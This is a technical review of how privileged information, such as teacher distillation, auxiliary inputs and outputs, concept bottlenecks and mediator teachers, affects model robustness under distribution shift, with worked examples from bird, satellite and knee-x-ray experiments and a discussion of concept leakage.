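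Developers often train a model by imitation first and then improve it with rewards. This might work in the two-door problem, since the student could look by chance and find that this raises its reward. Weihs and colleagues designed a harder version, Poisoned Doors, to show when it doesn't work. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that is the same every time. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good one changes from game to game. The teacher knows the good door and opens it. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher guesses among the three without a code and gets an average reward of −0.67. To do better through rewards, it would have to unlearn this habit and then enter the whole code by luck.

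### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that a teacher can succeed every time without improving its student at all. The task is to write a string of $T$ zeros and ones, and only the all-zeros and all-ones strings are correct. The student starts by choosing each digit with a separate fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability $2/2^T=2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten digits.

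During training, the student writes a complete string and the teacher sees all of it, including the last digit. The teacher then gives the digit it would write at each position, which for this teacher is always the student's last digit. If the student wrote 0110100101, for example, the teacher's string is ten ones. The teacher's string is correct whatever the student wrote.

At each position, the student has to match the teacher using only the earlier digits. Those digits don't help predict the last one, which is a separate coin flip, so over many strings the teacher outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever came before. The student's best match is to give 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each. It already does this, so perfect distillation leaves it unchanged.

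The student has everything it needs for this task. It could succeed every time by writing any first digit and repeating it. The teacher's strategy is useless to the student because it depends on a digit the student has not yet written.

Feng and colleagues also separate what a student can learn from what it can't. Let $q$ be the teacher's probabilities, $p$ the student's, and $\bar q$ the teacher's averaged over everything the student cannot see. With $A$ for the teacher's answer and $O$ for the student's observation,

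$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]=I(A;X^*\mid O)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)\big].$$

The left side is the usual distillation loss, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The term $I(A;X^*\mid O)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much $x^*$ still reveals about the teacher's answer once the student's observation is known. Training cannot reduce this term. In the string task it makes up the whole loss, $\ln 2\approx0.69$ at every position. The student may therefore have nothing to learn even when it differs greatly from the teacher.

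Relying on unrecoverable information doesn't always harm the student. If both doors were safe and the teacher chose between them by a coin flip hidden from the student, the mutual information would again be 0.69, but the copying student would lose nothing. Feng and colleagues show that the student benefits if the teacher's average change favours actions that lead to success when the student continues in its own way. The string task is a worst case built for the proof, so it doesn't show how often real teachers fail like this.

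Before training the student, developers can estimate how much the teacher's choices depend on information the student can't recover by training a throwaway model to predict those choices from the student's input. In the door problem, the throwaway model's accuracy would stay at 50% however long it trained. Low accuracy can also mean that the throwaway model is too weak. According to *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), even a close-up cropped from the student's own picture may be unrecoverable in practice if the student's encoding of the whole picture blurs the detail.

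### Closing the gap

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, is to copy the teacher only where the student can, and to learn from rewards elsewhere. Its loss is

$$\mathbb E_s\big[w(s)\,L_{\text{imitate}}(s)+(1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\big],\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha\,d(s)}.$$

To find $d(s)$, ADVISOR trains an extra output of the student's network only by imitation and measures how far that output's choices remain from the teacher's. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls as $d(s)$ grows. In front of the two doors, the extra output gives each door 50% and the teacher gives one of them 100%, so $d=\ln2$. With $\alpha=4$, imitation gets a weight of only 1/16, and the student can learn from rewards to look. After it has looked, the extra output and the teacher agree, so $d=0$ and the student learns from the teacher which door to open.

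In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned 1, the best possible score for an agent that doesn't know which door is good. Imitation alone earned −0.59, rewards alone earned 0, and the usual combinations of the two earned −0.17. In a simulation where an agent had to reach a given point in a building, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for rewards. When the agent had to find a type of object instead, ADVISOR succeeded 30% of the time, far above imitation's 14% but slightly below the 32% from rewards alone, although it had learned faster early on. ADVISOR also requires a reward, which developers may not have for the behaviour they want.

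Another remedy is to restrict the teacher's information. *RAIL* (2026) trains the teacher on a representation that contains only what the student could also recover from its own observations, and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) hides information from the teacher in a similar way. A teacher without information about which door is safe would have to look first, and a student could copy that and earn 0.9. Both papers report better students than those trained with strong alternative methods, but the teacher has to solve a harder problem.

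Developers can also give the student more information, such as the recent history that RMA supplies. Or they can choose different privileged information. *ViCuR* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models that read images, the student learned more from descriptions of evidence in the picture than from the answer.

If none of this is practical, training without a privileged teacher may be better. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as a trade-off. Copying an expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the hidden information, but it can fail in the ways described above.

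### Information that stops being reliable

Some information is easy to recover but a bad choice. Suppose developers trained the bird classifier to predict the type of background as an extra target. Every photograph shows its background, so the model could learn to do this well. But the background would stop predicting the species once the backgrounds were shuffled, and good background features might make it even easier for the model to learn the shortcut of identifying species by background.

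*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of using extra information when the data shift. A model with auxiliary inputs receives $x^*$ alongside $x$. A model with auxiliary outputs is first pre-trained to predict $x^*$ from $x$, then uses the features it learned to predict $y$. Auxiliary inputs are also present at test time, so only the output version uses privileged information in the strict sense. Even developers who could always supply $x^*$ may do better to use it only in training.

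In one of their tasks, $x$ is a series of satellite measurements of a place, $y$ is one of six types of land cover, such as grassland, and $x^*$ is climate data. The labelled examples come from outside Africa, and the OOD test uses places in Africa.

Their theory uses a linear model:

$$w=Bx,\qquad y=\theta_w^\top w+\theta_u^\top u+\varepsilon,\qquad x^*=Aw+Cu.$$

Here $w$ is a small set of features of $x$ that affect both $y$ and $x^*$, which makes them mediators between $x$ and $y$ in causal terms. The hidden variables $u$ also affect $y$ and $x^*$, but $x$ contains no information about them. For land cover, $w$ might describe how green a place is in each season, and $u$ might describe its soil. The rest of the variation in $y$ is noise, $\varepsilon$. Under a shift, the distributions of $x$ and $u$ may change, but the equations stay the same.

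On familiar data, auxiliary inputs help because a model with both $x$ and $x^*$ can work out $u$. If $u$ adds a variance of 4 to $y$ and the noise adds 1, the lowest possible squared error is 5 with $x$ alone and 1 with both.

The same inputs can make predictions worse in a new setting, even if the equations relating the variables stay the same. In Xie and colleagues' example, $x^*$ has two parts. One is useful and the other, $u_2$, has no effect on $y$, so its correct weight is zero. With limited, noisy data, the model will learn a slightly wrong weight for $u_2$, say 0.02. In training, $u_2$ stays between −1 and 1, so this error changes a prediction by at most 0.02. If $u_2$ ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 in the new setting, the same error can change a prediction by 20. A model that never receives $x^*$ avoids this error because it has no weight for $u_2$.

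### Why auxiliary outputs are safer in theory

Xie and colleagues prove that in this linear setting, pre-training on auxiliary outputs does not increase the expected OOD error. For every shifted distribution $Q$ that the setting allows,

$$\mathbb E[R_Q(f_{\text{out}})]\le\mathbb E[R_Q(f_{\text{base}})],$$

where the baseline $f_{\text{base}}$ ignores $x^*$, and the expectation includes the luck of the draw in the training data.

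The proof has two steps. With unlimited unlabelled pairs of $x$ and $x^*$, pre-training finds exactly those directions in $x$ that make up $w$. The model then has to estimate the effect of only a few features on $y$, where the baseline has to estimate the effect of every coordinate of $x$. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, $x'$ a new input and $v$ the variance of $y$ that $x$ cannot explain. The expected extra errors at $x'$ are

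$$\text{baseline: } v\,x'^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x',\qquad\text{auxiliary outputs: } v\,x'^\top\hat B^\top(\hat BX^\top X\hat B^\top)^{-1}\hat Bx',$$

where $\hat B$ is the map that pre-training found. The error with auxiliary outputs is never larger, whatever $x'$ is.

For example, suppose $x$ consists of greenness and haze, and only greenness affects $y$ and $x^*$. Haze barely varied in training, so the sums of squares in $X^\top X$ are 100 for greenness and 1 for haze, and the two variables are uncorrelated. If $v=1$ and both variables equal 2 in a new place, the baseline's expected extra error is $4/100+4/1=4.04$, nearly all from its poor estimate of the effect of haze. Pre-training has removed haze from the features, which leaves an error of 0.04. In a place with no haze, the two errors would be equal.

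This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true relations and the models must both be linear. The true relations must stay fixed, so measurements that indicate grassland in Asia must also indicate it in Africa. $x^*$ must also reflect every feature in $w$. If $y$ depended on greenness and moisture but $x^*$ only on greenness, pre-training could discard moisture and make the model worse.

The theory also excludes the hardest version of the bird problem, because it requires that no input feature in the training data be an exact linear function of the others. When each species has its own background, features of the bird and the background can determine each other exactly, so the labels can't show which matters. In Xie and colleagues' linear setting, the baseline would find the right rule with enough labelled data. The theorem is therefore about reducing estimation errors that a shift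 would magnify, not about choosing between rules that fit the data equally well.

### What happened on satellite data

Xie and colleagues tested neural networks on land cover and on deciding from a colour satellite image whether a place is mostly cropland. In the cropland task, $x^*$ was the location's coordinates and data from other frequency bands that show vegetation. The labelled examples came from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the OOD test used Indiana and Kentucky.

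| Accuracy | Baseline | Auxiliary inputs | Auxiliary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, familiar regions | 75.9% | 76.6% | 72.5% |
| Land cover, Africa (OOD) | 58.3% | 54.8% | 61.0% |
| Cropland, familiar states | 94.5% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Cropland, new states (OOD) | 90.3% | 84.2% | 91.6% |

In both tasks, auxiliary inputs raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it in new places. Auxiliary outputs raised accuracy in new places by a modest 2.7 and 1.3 points. A developer who looked only at familiar data would have chosen auxiliary inputs both times.

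The drop from 75.9% to 72.5% on familiar land cover also shows that the theorem's assumptions don't hold there. The theorem covers every allowed test distribution, including one identical to the training distribution, so it predicts no loss on familiar data either. The assumptions may fail because average climate reflects only some of the features that identify land cover.

Xie and colleagues then varied the source of the unlabelled examples for land-cover pre-training, using about a quarter as many as before. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7% with examples from familiar regions only, no better than the baseline's 58.3%. Accuracy was 59.3% with only African examples and 59.8% with a mixture. The error ranges overlap, so these results are only suggestive, and the same test on cropland found no significant differences.

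Data from familiar regions might not be enough for a neural network. In the linear model, the map is the same everywhere, so a model that learns it outside Africa has also learned it for Africa. But a neural network can fit the relation between measurements and climate well in the regions it has seen and badly elsewhere. Pre-training on African examples makes its features work there too, even without African land-cover labels. Developers therefore need $x$ and $x^*$, but not $y$, from places like those where they will use the model, and they can't collect this data if they can't anticipate the shift.

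Xie and colleagues' full method, In-N-Out, uses $x^*$ as both input and output. A model that takes $x^*$ as input labels extra examples from familiar regions, where it is accurate. A network pre-trained to predict $x^*$ is then trained on both these labels and the real ones, and the final model does not need $x^*$. It reached 77.4% on familiar land cover and 61.5% in Africa, avoiding the loss on familiar data while keeping the gain elsewhere. The labelling model is a privileged teacher, and its student can't recover $u$. That does no harm here because the student is making predictions, and averaging over $u$ is correct for prediction. In the linear theory, the teacher even helps, because it can account for variation due to $u$ that would otherwise look like noise to the student.

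The effect of auxiliary inputs also depends on which ones developers choose. When Xie and colleagues removed the coordinates from the cropland inputs and kept the vegetation data, accuracy on familiar states fell back to about the baseline, but accuracy on new states improved by 1.5%. Coordinates help a model make predictions for places between those it has seen, but give it no sound basis for predictions beyond them. On a third task, predicting gender from photographs of celebrities, attributes such as beards and make-up improved accuracy both on familiar photographs and on OOD ones, in which people wore hats. But when Xie and colleagues added attributes one at a time, some raised accuracy on familiar photographs and lowered it on OOD ones. Developers with labels from several regions could look for such cases by leaving one region out of training and comparing how different auxiliary inputs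 affect accuracy there.

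## Training a model to predict through human-named concepts

A network that predicts wing colour as an extra output can still name the species from the background. A concept bottleneck is designed to prevent this. The privileged information is a list of $k$ human-named concepts for each training example, which Koh and colleagues write as $c$, and the model has to compute its answer from its own predictions of them:

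$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

In their bird model, $g$ is an image network that predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings, and $f$ is a single linear layer that turns those predictions into a score for each of 200 species. In their knee model, $g$ predicts ten features that radiologists grade on an x-ray, such as bone spurs, and $f$ uses them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers can convert almost any network to this design by giving one layer $k$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept.

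### Three ways to train the two maps

Let $L_C$ be the loss for predicting the concepts, added up over all $k$ of them, and $L_Y$ the loss for predicting the target. Koh and colleagues compare three procedures:

- Independent training fits the two maps separately. It chooses $g$ to minimise $\sum_i L_C(g(x_i),c_i)$ and $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i),y_i)$. So $f$ learns from the true concepts, although it will receive predicted ones once deployed.
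- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then chooses $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)),y_i)$. This lets $f$ learn to discount a concept that $g$ often gets wrong.
- Joint training fits both maps at once by minimising $\sum_i\big[L_Y(f(g(x_i)),y_i)+\lambda L_C(g(x_i),c_i)\big]$.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the target. Joint training approaches ordinary training as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and sequential training as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda=0.01$ for birds. At that setting, a drop of 0.1 in the species loss offsets a rise of up to 10 in the total concept loss, or about 0.09 for each attribute. Joint training can therefore move the concept predictions somewhat away from their labels to improve the target prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that none of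 the three procedures stops a concept's unit from also carrying other information.

### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

Koh and colleagues call their set of birds on shuffled backgrounds TravelingBirds. The table compares errors there with errors on ordinary bird photographs:

| Model | Species errors, ordinary | Species errors, shuffled | Concept errors, ordinary | Concept errors, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
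| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottlenecks reduced error by 13 to 14.5 percentage points when the backgrounds were shuffled. Joint training had an error rate about four points lower than independent training on ordinary birds, but that advantage disappeared under the shift. The standard model still identified 37% of the birds correctly after the shuffle, so it had learned a mixture of rules and did not rely on the background alone.

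A network with an auxiliary concept loss had the lowest error rate on ordinary bird images, 16.2%. Koh and colleagues don't report how such a network did on shuffled backgrounds, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of training on concept labels.

They attribute the improvement to species sharing concepts, so that each concept appears with several backgrounds. In training, "forest path" and "cuckoo" always occur together, so their correlation is 1. The 112 attributes are those that at least 10 species have, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which reuses the dataset, notes. If all species have equally many photographs, the correlation between "forest path" and an attribute that the cuckoo shares with nine other species is 0.31, and for an attribute that half of all species have, it is 0.07.

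But the concept errors roughly doubled under the shift, which suggests that $g$ had still learned to predict some attributes partly from the background. With 112 attributes, an error rate of 7% means about eight wrong attributes per bird, up from about four, and $f$ has to use that list to distinguish 200 species.

The labels probably encouraged the shortcut because they are the same for every bird of a species. Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote among the original annotations. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that they matched what annotators had recorded for each photograph on only about 82% of attributes. A bird may be labelled with a leg colour when its legs are hidden behind a branch, or males and females may share a label even though they look different. A model can get such labels right only by working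 out the species from other evidence, and in TravelingBirds the easiest evidence to use is the background.

Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and they caution that the result depends on which shift occurs. It is not enough for many species to share a concept. Suppose one concept were "the species' name begins with a letter from A to M". About half the species might share it, so its correlation with any one background would be as low as that of a very common wing colour. But those birds have no visible feature in common, so $g$ would have to recognise each species first, and it would be as likely as before to rely on the background to do so.

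### A bound that assumes no shift

Concepts can also help when nothing shifts, by making the target easier to learn. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the concepts are a linear function of $d$ normally distributed inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. As the number of training examples grows, the excess errors of an independent bottleneck and a standard model satisfy

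$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}}\ \le\ \frac{k/d+r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2}.$$

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, the target noise is 1 and the concept noise is 0.1, then $r$ is 0.1 and the bottleneck's excess error is at most $(0.1+0.1)/(1+0.1)\approx0.18$ times the standard model's. This limit rises to 0.55 if the concepts are as noisy as the target, and to 0.92 if the concept noise is 10, which removes most of the advantage. The concepts help because they give the model a cleaner signal than the target does, and because the model has few quantities left to estimate once it has them.

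The derivation assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it can't explain the result on shuffled backgrounds. It also assumes that the concepts contain everything that matters for the target. There are 112 bird concepts and far more pixels in a photograph, so $k/d$ is tiny, yet the bottlenecks made more errors than the standard model on ordinary photographs. For knees, where radiologists use the ten concepts to assign the grade, the joint bottleneck had a lower typical error than the standard model, 0.418 of a grade against 0.441.

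### Which concepts should survive a shift

A concept bottleneck doesn't require its concepts to have any causal connection to the target. For example, Koh and colleagues note that a bottleneck could use swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Its predictions can then be wrong when the swelling has another cause. *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information* (Zapzalka and Makar, 2026) therefore restricts the privileged information to mediators, which lie on the causal path between the target and the input.

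Arthritis $y$ changes the knee joint $m$, which changes the x-ray $x$. Shortcuts $v$, such as a metal token that one hospital places beside the knee, also change the x-ray. They may be correlated with the disease because that hospital treats sicker patients, but they neither cause it nor result from it.

The 2024 workshop version assumes that the disease affects the x-ray only through $m$, that $m$ can be recovered exactly from the x-ray, and that only the relation between the shortcuts and the disease can differ between hospitals.

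Suppose the joint measurements of one patient leave the chance of arthritis at exactly 50%. In the training data, the token appears in 90% of x-rays with arthritis and 10% of those without. For this patient, an ordinary model with unlimited data will learn to predict

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=90\%$$

if the token is there, and 10% if it isn't. Those are the correct probabilities at the training hospitals. At a hospital where the token is more common beside healthy knees, they could be exactly the wrong way round. A model that predicts from $m$ alone gives 50% in every hospital. The price is accuracy on familiar data, where the ordinary model is right about 90% of such borderline patients and the other model about half.

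A mediator bottleneck model predicts $m$ from $x$ and then $y$ from $m$, just as a concept bottleneck does with concepts. Its drawback is that it may need two large models in deployment, and if $m$ is an image, such as a bird cut out of its background, one of them has to produce that image. Zapzalka and Makar's alternative, TIPMI, uses the mediator only in a teacher:

$$t(m)=\mathbb E[y\mid m],\qquad s(x)=\mathbb E[t(m)\mid x].$$

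The teacher $t$ predicts the disease from the mediator, and the student $s$ learns to match the teacher from the x-ray. The teacher never sees $x$, so the token does not affect the target it gives the student. Because $x$ determines $m$, the ideal student's answer depends only on $m$. Zapzalka and Makar prove that this makes the ideal student invariant to every shortcut at once, including those nobody has thought of. By contrast, the averaged answers of the perfect teacher that sees both $x$ and $x^*$ only teach the student the rule that ordinary training finds.

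### What the student can still get wrong

The theorem describes the ideal student, but training may produce a different one. Suppose a token appears on every x-ray that shows arthritis and on no others. A student that uses only the token makes the same prediction for every arthritic x-ray, so it can match a teacher that is certain about every patient but not one that is more confident about badly worn joints than mildly worn ones.

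Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, consists of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The teacher sees each bird on a black background. The bird alone determines the label, so an ideal teacher would always be certain and would add nothing to the labels. A real teacher is less sure of some birds than others, and that uncertainty is probably why the method works on this dataset.

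A large teacher may lose this uncertainty by memorising its training labels. To avoid that, Zapzalka and Makar split the training data into several parts. For each part, they train a teacher on the other parts and use it to label the part it has not seen. The student learns from all of these labels. On Waterbirds and a set of food reviews, students did significantly better with splitting than without it. On the knee data, where the teacher was a small network and less prone to memorising, splitting made no difference.

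The TIPMI experiments used shortcuts that predicted the label perfectly in training. In the knee experiment, the teacher received 16 measurements of joint width, and the shortcut was a black box on the x-ray that imitated a metal token. For both birds and knees, TIPMI ranked cases about as well as an ordinary model when the shortcut stayed in place, and better in every other test distribution.

The food review experiment was designed to violate the assumption about mediators. The task was to predict whether a reviewer gave at least four stars. The mediator was the reviewer's short summary, which leaves out much of the information in the full review. The shortcut was a string of extra letters attached to common words. TIPMI still did better on most test distributions, but worse on those close to the training data.

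The method also has an efficiency bound. For linear teachers, the usual measure of how easily a set of rules can fit noise is proportional to the maximum size of the teacher's input. If the useful part of the input, the mediator, has a maximum size of 3 and the irrelevant part 4, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ for a teacher given both parts and to 3 for a teacher given only the mediator. The bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so the mediator teacher needs about 36% as many examples for the same guarantee. Like Koh and colleagues' bound, this one assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

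### Naming the shortcut instead

Developers sometimes know more about what a model should ignore than about what it should use. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) use labels for the shortcut, such as whether a bird is on land or water, and penalise the model in training if its predictions depend on the shortcut in ways that the causal graph rules out. They found that this makes models more robust to distribution shift and reduces the number of examples needed, even when the data contain no shortcut.

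This approach protects only against shortcuts that developers have labelled. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) extends it to several shortcuts but still needs labels for each. The penalty also needs training examples that separate the shortcut from the target, such as some waterbirds on land. In TravelingBirds, only 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs of species and background type occur in training. Mediators are more useful in such a case, but someone has to know what they are and measure them.

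### Taking concepts out of a trained model

When a bottleneck's concepts come from an automatic procedure, an expert may find "harbour" or "lake" among those a bird classifier uses. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons why deleting these concepts may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted ones that it can no longer do the task.

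Both problems appear in an experiment by Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. Their Waterbirds model scores each image against written concepts, using a network trained to match pictures with text. It then applies a separate curve to each concept's score and adds up the results. Its training images showed landbirds only on land and waterbirds only on water. The researchers sorted the concepts by hand into bird concepts, such as "duck-like body", and background concepts. They then removed the background concepts, either leaving the rest of the model unchanged or retraining it on the bird concepts only.

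| Accuracy | Original | Background concepts removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 58.0% | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 89.3% | 36.1% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| Average over the two classes | 70.4% | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Without retraining, the model classified nearly every bird as a landbird, because it had lost the concepts that had pushed its score toward "waterbird". The accuracy of a linear model using the same kind of scores fell from 67.8% to 50%, which is chance, but rose to 71.6% with retraining. In a similar test on another dataset, where most beds in the training photographs had cats on them, removing the cat concept from a linear model reduced its accuracy on beds from 78% to zero.

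Bénard and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their conclusion that the bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification. The retrained model uses only concepts named after parts of birds, yet it recognises 83% of waterbirds on water and 41% on land, which is worse than guessing. If "duck-like body" measured only the body, the background would not make such a difference. The scores evidently still depend on the water, even though the model no longer uses the concept "lake".

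Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore also retrains the part of the model that computes the concepts. It uses the model's scores for the unwanted concepts as estimated shortcut labels, then weights each training image so that those scores are independent of the target. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, 90% of waterbirds are on water, and 90% of landbirds are on land. Waterbirds on water then make up 45% of the images, but would make up 25% if bird and background were independent, so each gets a weight of $25/45\approx0.56$. Each waterbird on land gets $25/5=5$, nine times as much. Because a few heavily weighted images can make training unstable, the method also alters some of the common images, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. CBDebug improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model.

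### Choosing the concepts

The concepts must contain enough information to predict the target. Developers can check this before training on any images by training a classifier on the true concepts alone. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with the annotators' attributes for each bird photograph, the best of three kinds of classifier predicted species with only 37.5% accuracy. The annotations are noisy, so this is not a strict upper limit, but the joint bottleneck's 80% accuracy can't come from those attributes alone. If the concepts are insufficient, developers can add more. They can also give the model a direct connection from input to target, as Koh and colleagues suggest, but the model can learn shortcuts through that connection too.

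The model must also be able to predict the concepts from its input, which can conflict with sufficiency. Species-wide bird labels are sufficient because each species has its own list of attributes, but some of those attributes are not visible in a given photograph. Labels for what each photograph shows are easier to predict from visible evidence but don't identify the species. The knee concepts avoid the conflict because radiologists grade them from the same x-ray that the model receives and use them to decide the severity.

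Finally, each concept should be less correlated with the shortcut than the target is. Where that correlation is imperfect in the training data, developers can measure it by blanking out the birds and training small models to predict the target and each concept from the backgrounds alone. If the background predicts a concept as well as it predicts the target, that concept offers no protection against the shortcut. This condition is harder to meet with two classes than with 200. If webbed feet alone separated waterbirds from landbirds, they would be exactly as correlated with water as the label is. Concepts that occur in both classes, such as a long neck or a hooked beak, are individually less correlated with water, and several of them together may still identify the class.

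Automatic selection can undermine this last requirement. *AnyBottle* (2026) chooses the concepts that best reproduce an existing model's answers, and if that model uses a shortcut, so will the bottleneck. Mediator teachers need similar care. For medical images, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) recommends removing the most easily learned shortcuts from the teacher's training data first, because those do the most harm. The right choice of concepts also depends on the shift developers expect. Wing colour is a sensible concept for birds photographed in new places, but beak shape would be safer for photographs taken at dusk.

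## When concept labels fail to fix what the model has learned

Developers usually judge a bottleneck's concepts by their accuracy, or how often each concept's score falls on the right side of a cut-off for inputs like those in training. High accuracy does not show what other information the score contains or which part of the input it came from.

### Scores that contain more than the concept

Most concept bottlenecks pass a score such as 0.9 to the final layer instead of a plain yes or no. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a toy task whose target is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose each concept is present in half the examples, independently of the other, and a model gives the first concept these scores:

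| First concept | Second concept | Target | Score for first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts the first concept correctly every time. But the final layer can also predict the target correctly every time by checking whether this score is above 0.2, without using the second concept. The score leaks information about the target that the concept itself does not contain.

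Parisini and colleagues measure this concept leakage as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the target and $I$ is mutual information. In the example, the true concept removes 38% of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A companion measure captures how much each score reveals about the other concepts.

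Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the concept scores to help predict the target. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues also found leakage without joint training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to recognise fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither, so the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. With the true concept labels it could have reached only 50% accuracy, but with the probabilities it reached 69%. A probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance differs from digit to digit. The "four" score closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

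Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottlenecks on knee x-rays with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the radiologists' true value had a typical error of 0.80 of a grade. The jointly trained bottleneck, which had to predict the concept from the x-ray, had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. The single score must therefore have carried much more information than its concept. Independent and sequential training with the same single concept gave errors of 0.79 and 0.75.

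### Replacing predictions with the truth

Replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones makes leakage easier to detect. If the concepts represent what their labels describe, this should improve the final prediction. In the toy example, it lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, even though every replacement is correct. When only the second concept is present, the true value of the first is 0, and replacing the predicted 0.4 with 0 changes the final layer's output from 1 to 0.

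Koh and colleagues ran this intervention test on their knee models. With the concept weight $\lambda$ at 1, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. With $\lambda=0.01$, replacing predictions with true values slightly increased the error. Training had put so little weight on the concept labels that the final layer relied on scores that didn't match them well.

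Measuring ordinary accuracy can completely miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of images of three-dimensional shapes, both with perfect concept accuracy and perfect target accuracy. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, one model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts from the start, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. The replacement removed only the fractional parts of the scores, without changing any yes-or-no answer. The comparison with a separately trained final layer matters because a layer that is too simple for the task can also do badly on true concepts without any leakage.

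A model can pass the test and still have leakage. A concept embedding model, for example, produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and setting the concept to its true value selects one of them. If developers also set concepts to their true values during training, the model can learn to put extra information about the target into whichever vector the true value will select. Correcting a concept can then improve the answer because of this extra information rather than because the concept is now right. Parisini and colleagues found this leakage on two of five datasets, one of them the bird photographs.

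*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds another test for leakage, which retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the target, so high accuracy means the model is getting that information in some other way. In this and a related test, the paper reports no sign of leakage in its own model, but strong leakage in one that uses automatically generated concepts and gets class information from their continuous scores.

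The simplest remedy is to train the two parts independently and pass only yes-or-no values to the final layer, which brought both of Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures close to zero. This can reduce accuracy, because the model loses whatever the leaked information contributed. It also may not be enough when the list of concepts is long, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about images of digits. Raising $\lambda$ also reduces leakage, though not to zero, and when $\lambda$ is above about 10 the model may learn the target badly.

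Bénard and colleagues attribute some leakage to the linear final layer that most concept bottleneck models use. If the true relation between concepts and labels is not linear, correlated concepts can compensate for one another's errors, so training selects irrelevant concepts. Replacing the linear layer with non-linear curves reduces the number of concepts needed, but their retrained Waterbirds model still depended on the water in the background.

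Most of this evidence comes from data similar to the training data. On the shuffled backgrounds of TravelingBirds, independent training did no better than joint training, so keeping the target from influencing the concept scores gave no extra protection there.

### Concepts read from the wrong place

A detector for tail colour can do well in training by using body colour, since the two often match. It will then be wrong about a bird whose tail and body colours differ in a way that didn't appear in the training data.

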